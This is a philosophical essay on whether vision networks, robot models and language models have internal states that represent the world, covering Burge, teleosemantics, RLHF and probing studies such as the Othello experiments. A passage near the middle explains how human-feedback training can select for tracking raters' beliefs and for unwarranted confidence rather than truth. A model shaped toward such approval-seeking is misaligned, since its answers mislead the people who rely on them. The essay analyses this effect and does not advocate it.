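Evidence from inside the networks is also suggestive. In networks like VGGT, attention weights determine how much each patch of a picture affects the processing of the others. Bonnen and colleagues selected points on an object in one of two pictures and found that, in a middle layer, the attention from each point went mainly to the same part of the object in the other picture. They did this for a few examples and describe the result as qualitative.

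VGGT seems to have much of what shape constancy requires. Its responses still depend on an object's form when the viewpoint, and so the picture, changes. It is trained to estimate the distance of real surfaces, so it is natural to describe its mistakes as mistakes about the scene. But it might succeed by matching one small patch of surface at a time, without any state that corresponds to the shape of the whole object. Bonnen and colleagues don't report changing its activations, and their trials don't include scenes designed to mislead. A good test would be whether VGGT, given one picture taken through the peephole of an Ames room, estimates the depths of an ordinary rectangular room.

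### Illusions as a test

An illusion can show which assumptions a visual system relies on. Biscione and colleagues tested networks on three illusions that affect apparent size. They attached a small decoder to each network and trained it to estimate, for example, the length of a line from pictures with the parts of the illusion scrambled. They then gave it the complete illusion and checked whether its estimates were wrong in the same way as people's.

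Most of the networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion. Results were mixed for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger when smaller circles surround it. Most networks did show the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, but some of the decoders' estimates were ten times the true size. The missing illusions do not show that the networks lack constancies. A system can represent length while relying on different assumptions from ours, and some of these illusions have no accepted explanation even in people. The Ponzo illusion would be more relevant, because psychologists often explain it by how we infer depth. Biscione and colleagues provide pictures for it but did not include it in their experiments.

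They did find signs that networks fill in hidden parts of shapes. A square partly behind another shape looks much like a square with a piece cut out of it. The networks' responses to the partly hidden square were closer to their responses to a whole square, as expected if the networks complete the hidden part. Completing a shape goes beyond what is visible in the picture, as perception does on Burge's account. However, their main results come from whichever layer showed the largest effect, and they warn that some of the similarities with people disappear under closer analysis.

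### Objects and the apparatus of identity

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that convolutional networks can't represent objects, even if they do well on all these tests. He accepts Buckner's description of how the networks work, and thinks that working this way is what prevents them from representing objects. Suppose a network has learned from a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle. The red triangle is similar to the red square in colour and to the green triangle in shape. Lopes asks what makes the first similarity one of *colour*. If the answer is only that it resembles earlier cases of similarity, we can ask the same question about those, and so on forever. If the answer is that both things are red, it assumes the content that similarity was supposed to explain. Edmund Husserl used this argument against earlier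 empiricists, and Jerry Fodor later made a similar one.

Lopes concludes that the network only gathers similar features into bundles, which Quine called "half-entities". To represent objects, it would also need the apparatus of identity and quantification that Quine demanded. Lopes proposes a hybrid in which statistical learning brings a system close to a category and then triggers a separate symbol in a language of thought, an inner code with a sentence-like structure.

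Burge would almost certainly reject this. Lopes cites *Origins of Objectivity* for the list of devices, but Burge argues there against Quine's requirement. The regress also starts only if a network must represent the respect in which things are similar before it can group them, an assumption that Burge criticises in other philosophers. A network's weights can make a unit respond to red things even if nothing in the network represents redness as their common feature, just as a visual system can operate on a principle that it doesn't represent. We still need to explain why the unit's activity is about red surfaces and not certain pixel values, but Burge would look for that explanation in the system's relations to its environment, and quantifiers would not supply it.

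Lopes's case is stronger for concepts in the demanding sense, which have to enter into logical relations. Buckner says he isn't trying to explain those. Part of Lopes's complaint also remains a problem on Burge's own view. Burge thinks that every perceptual state singles out a particular thing, and the label "board" doesn't single out one of two boards in a photograph. Lopes quotes an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which a network can become very good at recognising pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter but treats them as a category of similar pictures and has no idea of him as an individual human being.

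### Can a classifier respond to individual things?

Salay argues in *An Unconventional Look at AI* that classifiers never interact with individual things. A network that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs deals only with pixels, and it succeeds because certain patterns of pixels reliably go with cats. Each step of its processing is far too small and quick to be an interaction with a cat. She compares perception to locomotion. A car's parts make its movement possible, but the whole car travels. Similarly, she holds that only a whole individual perceives, and that it does so by interacting directly with objects. She adds that classifiers will always be brittle, since changing a low-level feature in a way that the training did not cover can make them fail.

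The claim about pixels, taken alone, would wrongly imply that a cat can't see mice, because the cells in its retina respond only to light. Salay's argument therefore depends on the claim about whole individuals, and Burge largely agrees with her about that. They differ over how much interaction perception needs. Salay thinks that a system must sustain its interaction with an object before the object can become a symbol for the system. Burge doesn't require sustained interaction for perceiving an object, so the camper can single out her boot at a glance.

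Salay's argument works best against a classifier that sorts stored photographs, because the classifier processes each photograph separately and no activation lasts from one to the next. VGGT is a harder case because it matches the same part of an object across two pictures. But an exact duplicate of the object would produce the same match, so the task tests whether VGGT can match shapes, not whether it has picked out the same individual. A better test would be a video in which two identical boards change places. If a separate internal state followed each board, the system would be tracking individuals in a way that Salay thinks classifiers cannot.

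### How far machines meet Burge's criterion

No single study here tests everything that a constancy requires.

| Study | What it tests | Does a cue mislead? | Did researchers examine internal states? | Did they change those states to test their use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Answers about colour, size and shape | Not separated out | No | No |
| Min and colleagues | Judgements of relative distance | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
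| Bonnen and colleagues | Matching shapes across viewpoints | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Biscione and colleagues | Illusions and hidden parts of shapes | Yes | Yes | No |

VGGT comes closest to meeting the requirement of a stable response to a distal property, here shape. The best evidence of suitable errors comes from other models, in which Min and colleagues found mistakes about distance that resemble the camper's. The evidence for size constancy is weaker, because it consists of answers that a model could give without estimating any sizes. None of these studies shows that later processing uses the internal state as a measure of the property.

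Burge would also ask whether the best explanation of a network's behaviour has to refer to accuracy. This is plausible for VGGT, because the pictures it matches can differ in almost every pixel but have in common the form of an object in the scene. To explain its behaviour only by patterns in the pictures, we would have to identify what unites those patterns, and so far the object's form is the best candidate. For a classifier that relies on backgrounds and watermarks, the patterns alone explain its successes and failures well enough.

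Neither kind of system meets Burge's condition that perception belongs to a whole individual and serves its activities. VGGT estimates depths but does nothing with them, and this would be true even if an intervention showed that its states work exactly as a constancy should. Anyone who still thinks VGGT represents depth needs another reason to say that its states are *supposed* to match the scene, and its training is the obvious place to look for one.

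## Can training give internal states the function of representing?

VGGT's training program compared the network's depth estimates with recorded depths for the same scenes and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. States that help the network estimate depth exist partly because they helped it do so during training. Animals have hearts for a similar reason. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops pumping has failed at that function, regardless of what anyone thinks about it.

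According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemantic theories use functions of this kind to explain content, and most proponents trace these functions to natural selection or a similar process. On the simplest version, a state represents a thing if selection favoured the state for carrying information about that thing, and the state is in error when it fails to carry that information. Applying this to machines requires knowing whether training is similar enough to selection and what training selects for.

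### From information to function

Fred Dretske based his account of representation on information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) summarises his 1981 definition, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Nothing can carry false information in this sense, so the camper's visual state, triggered by a toy, did not carry the information that there was a scorpion on the floor. Dretske explained such errors by appealing to a learning period. If the camper learned to recognise scorpions from real ones, the state carried information about scorpions then and kept that content afterwards, so she is wrong when a toy triggers it.

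Jerry Fodor objected that a toy would also have triggered the state during the learning period if the learner had come across one, so even then the state indicated only that there was a scorpion or a toy. Dretske later relied more on function, arguing that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* it indicates that thing.

Ruth Millikan looked instead at how an animal uses the state. A frog's visual state makes its tongue shoot out, and this helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. On her view, the state represents food, and a frog that snaps at a moving piece of cardboard has made a mistake. Karen Neander thought content depends on what the state has the function of responding to. On her view, the visual state of a frog or toad has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, so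 it represents those, and the cardboard causes no error. Both theories allow for error, but in different cases.

Nicholas Shea's theory is broader and does not require a system to be alive. On this theory, an internal state has content if the system relies on the state's relation to the world, such as a correlation, to produce some result. The system must produce that result reliably in varied conditions, and a process such as evolution or learning must have stabilised this behaviour because of its consequences.

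### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person. Suppose the lightning duplicates the camper just as she sees the plastic scorpion. The duplicate jumps back too, and it seems obvious that she has made the same mistake. But she has no evolutionary ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends entirely on a history of evolution or learning, her states represent nothing, and she isn't wrong about the scorpion.

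The duplicate case, which many philosophers treat as a refutation of teleosemantics, also shows why these theories appeal to history. The camper and her duplicate both respond to convincing toy scorpions as they do to real ones, so their present responses do not determine whether the state is about scorpions alone or about scorpions and toys. The camper's past can determine this, because avoiding real scorpions helped her ancestors and avoiding toys did not. A defender of teleosemantics would have to find something else to determine what the duplicate's state is about.

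Shea accepts that the duplicate has no settled content at first. As Landau and Keren explain, he thinks she acquires it once she interacts with her surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, similarly suggests that Swampman's thoughts start out meaningless but that his brain quickly makes them match his surroundings better. That makes the result less strange, since the duplicate would lack content only briefly. The post adds that this answer isn't available to a theory that bases content on evolution alone.

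A machine could be in the duplicate's position if its random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model exactly. It would give the same answers but have no history of success. Ordinary copies of a model are different because developers copy the weights when the original works well, much as animals that do well leave offspring. Shea's answer applies less well to the accidental model than to the duplicate camper, because the model's weights never change unless someone trains it further, so it has little opportunity to acquire content by learning.

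### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent trains a network by making small changes to its weights that lower the loss. Suppose the training program calculates that increasing one weight slightly would raise the loss at a rate of 2 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.01, the program lowers the weight by 0.02, for example from 0.40 to 0.38.

Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough to natural selection to give internal states functions. The one important difference they see is that mutations are random, while training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. But they argue that both processes still set a clear standard for normal and abnormal performance. This seems right as far as randomness goes, since eyes would still have the function of seeing even if mutations had tended to improve eyesight.

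A more serious difference is that natural selection works on a population whose members compete, while gradient descent usually changes a single network. This is a problem for theories that define functions by competition within a population, but not for Dretske or Shea. They allow learning to confer functions, and a rat that learns a route through a maze does not compete with other rats either. Reinforcement learning is closer to competition, because the model produces several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

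Gradient descent is in one way more precise than natural selection, because the program calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss. But a trained network can still contain states that never helped it, just as a heart makes a noise that doesn't help it pump blood. To show that a state has a function, researchers would have to establish that it reduced the loss *during training*. They could save copies of the network at different stages and test how changing the state in each copy affects the loss. Biologists can rarely run such tests on an animal's ancestors.

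If gradient descent counts as selection, even very simple systems can have content, as Wojciech Kryszak points out in a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. He mentions PID controllers, simple devices that can keep an oven, for example, at a set temperature. Engineers adjust these controllers until they work, so the controllers' internal states also seem to exist because they guide successful behaviour. One could accept that such a device has simple content, as a plant's clock may. Otherwise the theory needs a further condition, such as Burge's requirement that accuracy explain something that causes and purposes don't explain.

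### How text could connect a model to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the most detailed teleosemantic argument about language models. It starts from a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about computers that manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters after another but never learns what they refer to. A language model, which works with vectors (lists of numbers), seems to be in the same position.

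Harnad proposed to connect symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another and doesn't explain how the sensory representation gets its content. They call the connection between a representation and the thing it is about "referential grounding". The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for it. An internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

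Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text can indirectly supply the causal relations between the world and a model. People write about dogs partly because they have met dogs, so a causal chain runs from dogs through people's sentences to the model's weights. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. The two authors also argue that the thing represented need not be a cause. A barometer's reading carries information about a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

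These comparisons show that a long or indirect connection is no obstacle in itself, but not that a system could depend on such connections for everything. Someone who reads about uranium has already seen and touched other metals, whereas a model trained only on text has no direct contact with anything. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a substantial difference from the biological case. But their causal condition requires only correlation with the world, however indirect, and the selection condition is harder to meet.

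### Selection for factual accuracy

A language model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning provides a standard of success outside text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common fine-tuning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by criteria that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

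Suppose a training prompt asks for the capital of Australia. "Canberra" scores better than "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. Training strengthens the internal states that help the model answer correctly, and it does so because those states carry information about such facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states have the function of carrying that information, and that the model misrepresents the world when they lead it to answer "Sydney".

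Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asks whether the functions that training gives a language model can be directed at particular things in the world. A related worry is that fine-tuning is only a small part of training. If the model already answered "Canberra" before fine-tuning, it would be odd if a slight adjustment turned a meaningless answer into one about a city. A teleosemanticist can reply that a state's function depends on why the state persists, not on how much it has changed. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and selection for flight could give them a new function while altering them only gradually. But this reply works only if fine-tuning for truthfulness kept the state in place. If the state would have survived any fine-tuning, truthfulness doesn't explain why it is there.

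### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text could sometimes be enough. Their best case is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. It receives only lists of moves, but the legal moves depend on the position of the pieces, so a state that tracks the position will lower the loss.

This works because the moves in a record of legal play are always consistent with the board, whereas ordinary text often makes false claims about the world. Suppose 70 per cent of the sentences about some topic in the training data repeat a popular misconception. The model then minimises its loss by giving the false continuation a probability of 0.7. A state that helped it do this would carry useful information about what people write, and the facts would matter only so far as they affected the writing.

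In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In one experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model a few colour names with the numbers computers use for them, and it then gave suitable numbers for other colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the task sets a standard which depends on the colours themselves, and they cite research comparing in-context learning to a temporary form of gradient descent. But in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and in an experiment like this nobody rewards good answers or corrects bad ones. The examples show what would count as success, but no state persists because it succeeded. For a theory based on selection, this is a much weaker case than fine-tuning.

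### Pictures, robot bodies and training to act

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, because text and the right kind of fine-tuning can meet both of their conditions. They also argue that neither a camera nor a body is sufficient. In the 2023 version of their paper, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but it would still only be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text.

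They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and conclude that its training gave it no function concerned with the world. This conclusion seems too quick. If predicting moves can favour states that track a board, matching captions could favour states that track the things in photographs. Captions are a less reliable guide to what is in a photograph than legal moves are to the state of a board, but a caption that mentions a dog usually belongs to a picture of one.

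Coelho Mollo and Millière have a stronger argument that a body alone does not give a language model's states new functions. SayCan is a robot system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody trains the language model on the results. If the robot drops a cup, nothing in the language model changes, so attaching the robot gives the model's states no new functions. RT-2 and OpenVLA are different because their developers trained each model to turn images and instructions into movements. They think this training favours states that carry information about the objects the robot handles.

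They say in their 2026 blog post that the most interesting cases are now models of this second type, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models learn from images, language, recorded movements and readings of the robot's own position. According to the post, training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states lead to actions that have the intended effect on the world. They also warn that the contents of such states may not match any human concept. For instance, a robot's states might sort objects by how they can be gripped, into groups that don't match our words for them.

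A model can be trained to act without being trained on whether its actions succeed. RT-2 and OpenVLA learned largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their loss compared the model's movement with a recorded one. When a demonstrator reached for a cup, the cup's position affected the loss only through the demonstrator's movement. Training is more directly connected to the cup when a robot tries to pick it up and learns from its own failures, because the reward depends on what happens to the cup. Such a robot also uses its states to guide its own activities, which Burge requires and VGGT does not do.

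### How language models fare on five conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein take a condition from each of several leading theories of content and argue that language models satisfy all of these conditions.

| Condition | Their evidence | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Probes can read properties off activations | Satisfied |
| States affect what the system does | Changing activations changes outputs, for example for grammatical number | Satisfied |
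| States support familiar patterns of reasoning | GPT-4 judges whether an object is a mop much as people do | Satisfied to a degree, with some negative results |
| Relations among states mirror relations among things | States for colour words partly match how similar the colours look to people | Satisfied, though structure alone may not settle what a state is about |
| Selection produced the states | Training retains weights that lower the loss | Broadly satisfied |

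They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They also say that some of these conditions come in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy a few of them slightly, and they think a language model satisfies them much better.

The survey makes it hard to dismiss content in language models on the basis of a single popular theory. It is less convincing as evidence that any particular state has content. Most theories require the same state to meet several conditions, but the survey's evidence for different conditions comes from different models. A state in one network may carry information, for example, while states in another may have the right structure.

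The evidence for selection is an analogy between training and evolution, rather than experiments like those cited for the other conditions. The analogy supports the claim that weights have the function of lowering the loss. But when the loss measures how well the model predicts text, that function might only be to predict text. To show that a state has the function of carrying information about dogs, one would have to show that the state was useful because it carried that information.

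### Tracking the facts or tracking what people believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have trouble meeting the selection condition. It concludes that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, or which tokens tend to appear together. Fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's answers. On this account, language models have representational content, but it concerns words and opinions. The paper adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand things about it.

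A simple case shows how fine-tuning could have this effect. Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 factual questions by their own beliefs, which are wrong on 50 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win approval 950 times, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would win it all 1,000 times. Training therefore favours the raters' beliefs wherever they differ from the facts.

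Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that there is always an intermediary between a representation and its object. A frog detects a fly through light, but few people conclude that the frog represents only light. Raters' beliefs might be the same kind of intermediary. But if the light is misleading and there is no fly, the frog gets nothing to eat, so its benefit depends on the fly itself. A model still gets its reward when a rater is mistaken, because the reward depends on what the rater believes. This is a good reason to think that ordinary human feedback selects for tracking raters' beliefs.

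The argument is weaker for other kinds of feedback. If raters check answers against reliable sources, they approve fewer false ones. Developers also train models on problems that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass certain tests. Code that passes may still not do what someone wanted, but the reward depends on whether it passes, which is a fact about the world and not about anyone's beliefs.

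Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, goes further and doubts that teleosemantics should apply to language models at all. He says the theory became credible by explaining creatures without language, which evolved to feed and flee, whereas language models are selected for linguistic adequacy and get their connection with the world from human raters. This objection does not apply to a network like VGGT, whose training scores the depths it predicts. It does show that we can't assume a theory developed for animals such as frogs also applies to language models. But a theory can apply to cases its inventors never considered, so Cojocariu's point about the theory's origins is less persuasive than the point about whose beliefs earn the reward.

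### When usefulness and accuracy come apart

Burge raises a more general objection to teleosemantics in *Origins of Objectivity*, where he argues that there is a "root mismatch" between representational error and failure of biological function. Natural selection favours what helps an animal survive and reproduce, and an inaccurate state can sometimes help as much as an accurate one, or more.

Suppose that failing to flee from a predator reduces an animal's fitness by 100 units and fleeing from nothing reduces it by 1. If the chance of a predator is *p*, the average loss is 100*p* from staying and 1 − *p* from fleeing, so fleeing is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. In 100 situations where the chance is 2 per cent, an animal that always flees loses an average of 98 units to false alarms, while one that never flees loses 200 to misses. If the alarm state of the animal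 that always flees represents a predator as present, the state is wrong 98 times out of 100. Yet the animal is behaving exactly as selection would favour, so it is hard to find any failure of function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the frequent false alarms of prey animals as ordinary misrepresentations. They think a state can have the function of carrying information about predators even if it usually fails to do so. Millikan similarly argues that fertilisation is the function of sperm, even though most never fertilise an egg, because the few that do explain why sperm exist. Likewise, the alarm helps when there is a predator, and the false alarms are only a drawback of having it. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing fails in a false alarm. Burge can reply that, of everything that contributed to survival, this answer relies only on the part that looks like accuracy. The animal's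 low threshold for alarm also contributed, and selection favoured it despite the errors.

The numbers also don't show whether the alarm state is inaccurate. The animal might correctly represent a 2 per cent chance of a predator and flee because that chance is high enough to make fleeing worthwhile. The bias would then be in its behaviour rather than its representation. To find out, one would have to check whether other behaviour that relies on the same state shows the same bias.

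Machine learning can reward accuracy directly. Suppose a network receives camera images of a field and outputs a probability *q* that a predator is present, and its loss is −log *q* when there is one and −log(1 − *q*) when there isn't. If the true chance is 2 per cent, an output of 0.02 gives an average loss of about 0.10, and an output of 0.67 gives about 1.09. The average is lowest when *q* equals the true chance, so exaggerating the danger increases it. The useful outputs, in the sense of those that training preserves, are therefore the accurate ones. VGGT's training similarly scores the error in its predicted depths.

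This considerably weakens the objection for such networks, but Burge has two replies. First, the loss scores the network's output, so a state inside the network could be biased as long as later layers corrected for the bias. Second, people must interpret the output as a probability or a depth before scoring it, so the training arguably relies on accuracy without explaining what accuracy is.

Engineers can also bring the mismatch back by changing the loss. If they count each miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the average loss is lowest when *q* = 100*p*/(100*p* + 1 − *p*). When the true chance *p* is 2 per cent, the best output *q* is about 0.67. The best output exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p* exceeds 1/101. Successful training will therefore make this network exaggerate the danger, as the animal seems to.

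Robots that learn from the results of their actions face the same difficulty. If training penalises knocking a cup over more than opening the gripper too wide, it will favour opening the gripper wider than the cup requires. The robot's state may then represent the cup as wider than it is, or it may represent the width correctly while the robot leaves a safety margin. A robot's training connects its states more closely with action than VGGT's training does, but less closely with accuracy.

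The mismatch is clearest when the reward is human approval. Suppose people approve of 80 per cent of confident answers and 50 per cent of hesitant ones, regardless of whether the answers are true. Training will then favour confidence even on questions where the model has an even chance of being wrong. Raters who know the facts reduce the problem, because false answers tend to lose their approval. How far fine-tuning can give a model the function of representing the world therefore depends on who or what scores its answers. Listing truthfulness among the criteria doesn't guarantee that training will give the model that function.

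### Looking forward instead of back

Cameron Buckner thinks that theories like Dretske's have trouble giving a state a definite content while leaving room for error. He has proposed a theory of content based on an agent's ability to notice when its predictions fail and represent things better in future, rather than on past selection. If the camper prods the plastic scorpion and it feels light and hollow, she will stop seeing such toys as scorpions. The way she would correct herself helps to explain why her earlier state was about scorpions alone, rather than scorpions and toys.

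The duplicate from the swamp would correct herself in the same way, so on this theory she could have content from the start. Trained networks may fit the theory less well, because the training program detects their errors and changes their weights. Once developers stop training an image classifier, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. A language model can revise an answer during a conversation if someone shows it a contrary result, but the correction usually lasts only as long as the text stays in its context window. A robot that continues to learn from its own failed predictions would fit Buckner's theory much better. On Dretske's theory, a frozen network can keep the content that its training gave it, whereas on Buckner's it might lose that content when training ends, even though it would still give the same outputs.

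## Do the internal states of language models represent the world or only text?

When someone asks a language model about Warsaw, the model's direct input (the proximal stimulus) is a string of tokens, and the city is the distal object. The word "Warsaw" changes the model's internal state. The resulting state could be about the city, or only about the word and the words that tend to appear near it.

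The training objective doesn't settle whether a language model's internal states represent the world or only text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. The objective determines what counts as doing well, but many kinds of internal process could do well at it. For example, natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave offspring, and eyes do this by letting organisms see their surroundings.

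Evidence that a model's internal state is about a city has to distinguish the city from its name. A state about Paris should be the same when a text says "Paris" and when it says "the French capital", but different when "Paris" means the town in Texas. Most importantly, the state should be able to be wrong about the city even when it fits the text perfectly, since otherwise it would be about the text.

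### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions on representation into tests that researchers can run on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. She treats these conditions as parts of a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

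In "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave" because the subject is singular, although the plural noun is closer to the gap. To test whether the model's activations carry information about the subject's grammatical number, researchers train a probe to predict it from the activations and then try the probe on new sentences. The mutual information between grammatical number *Z* and the activations *h* is I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*), the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *h*. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so an expected loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about grammatical number.

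To test for use, researchers remove this information and check whether the model gets worse at its task. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding therefore requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain, and suggests that plausible probes should usually be simple. The intervention also has to leave other information intact. The same activations may carry the grammatical number of both "children" and "man", and damaging both would make the result hard to interpret. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models*, when researchers erased information about grammatical number from one model, it became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

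*The Philosophy of Language Models* also describes a test for misrepresentation. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "wave", and a probe classifies the subject as plural. Researchers then change the activations until the probe classifies the subject as singular. If the model now predicts "waves", its mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject. But this assumes that the state is supposed to track the subject's number, which the experiment can't establish without a theory of content, such as one based on selection history.

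*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain success or failure. This is plausible, since someone can misread an accurate map and get lost, or follow a bad one and arrive by luck. The argument gives a reason not to use misrepresentation to detect representations, but it doesn't show that a state could be about something without being able to be wrong about it.

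The same paper objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes claims about representation less general. Harding chooses the task herself to avoid settling how a model's states connect with the world, and the properties she discusses are linguistic. A state could therefore meet all three criteria and be only about the sentence.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

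In the best-known attempt to find a state that is about something other than tokens, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on records of games of Othello, as described in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

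The network's input was a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without a board or the rules. Each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start had its own token. The network began with random weights, so nothing in it indicated which squares were adjacent. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 championship games, minus those they kept for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small network that can combine them in more complicated ways.

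| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is an illegal move | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Error of linear probe, best layer | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Error of nonlinear probe, best layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Memorisation can't explain the network's success at predicting legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still legal 99.98 per cent of the time.

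### Why a successful probe proves little

An error rate of 1.7 per cent may be weaker evidence than it seems that the network represents the board, because the probe is also trained and may work out some of the position itself. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a network might store only the list of moves. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the list, learn the rules of Othello from its own training and work out the position, in which case only the probe would represent the board.

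The probe's results on the untrained network make this explanation less likely. Random weights also pass on information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on that network. Training must therefore have made the position much easier to decode. But the trained network might compute the position and never use it, or use a different encoding from the one the probe found.

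To test whether the network uses the board information that the probe decodes, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board. If a white disc was on E6, for example, they made small changes to the activations, each calculated to raise the probability the probe assigned to black, until the probe classified the disc as black. Changing the activations in a single layer wasn't enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc from information about the earlier moves. They therefore changed them in several successive layers and then let the network predict the next move.

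They tried this on 1,000 boards that can occur in a game. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged and still scored the predictions against the altered board. Each illegal move among the top predictions takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the network made no errors on at least 94 per cent of the boards.

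Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 altered boards that no list of legal moves can produce, so the altered state couldn't simply represent a different list. The network's predictions still matched the position that the probe reported, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change. This is good evidence that the state encodes the arrangement of discs and that later layers use it.

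The experiment also creates something very like a misrepresentation. After the change, the state does not match the game in the transcript, and the network predicts moves that would be legal only if it did. Researchers could test whether the network's rare natural mistakes have the same cause. They could check whether the probe shows a wrongly coloured disc whenever the network predicts an illegal move, and whether correcting the disc corrects the prediction.

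### How much Othello shows about the world

In this 2022 work, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board wasn't linear, because their linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reanalysed the same network and found a linear encoding, so the earlier result partly reflected the researchers' method. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

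Other follow-ups count against the claim that the original network has a unified model of the game. *The Philosophy of Language Models* reports evidence that the network doesn't work out the position by one consistent method. It seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict, into a prediction that is usually right. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to choose between them. But these findings don't count against the claim that it has a state for each disc. Human vision also combines many unreliable cues to distance, and we still take it to represent distance.

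A more serious limitation is that the moves completely determine the position. A short program could work it out from the transcript, and the 20 million random games never took place on any board. The position is therefore a property of the list of moves, much as having a singular subject is a property of a sentence. The experiment does show that a network trained only to predict tokens can form states about something more abstract than tokens. But a record of legal play always matches the board, so the experiment doesn't show what a model's states would track if the text and the facts disagreed.

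### Colour, place and time

Ordinary language models offer better opportunities to compare text with the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) describes a study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three language models colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", then compared the resulting activations with a standard system of colour coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had processed only text.

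Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar for places and dates. Linear probes could estimate a landmark's location and an event's date from a model's activations. Activity along one direction in the network followed the order of events, so an event that fell between two others in time produced a value between theirs.

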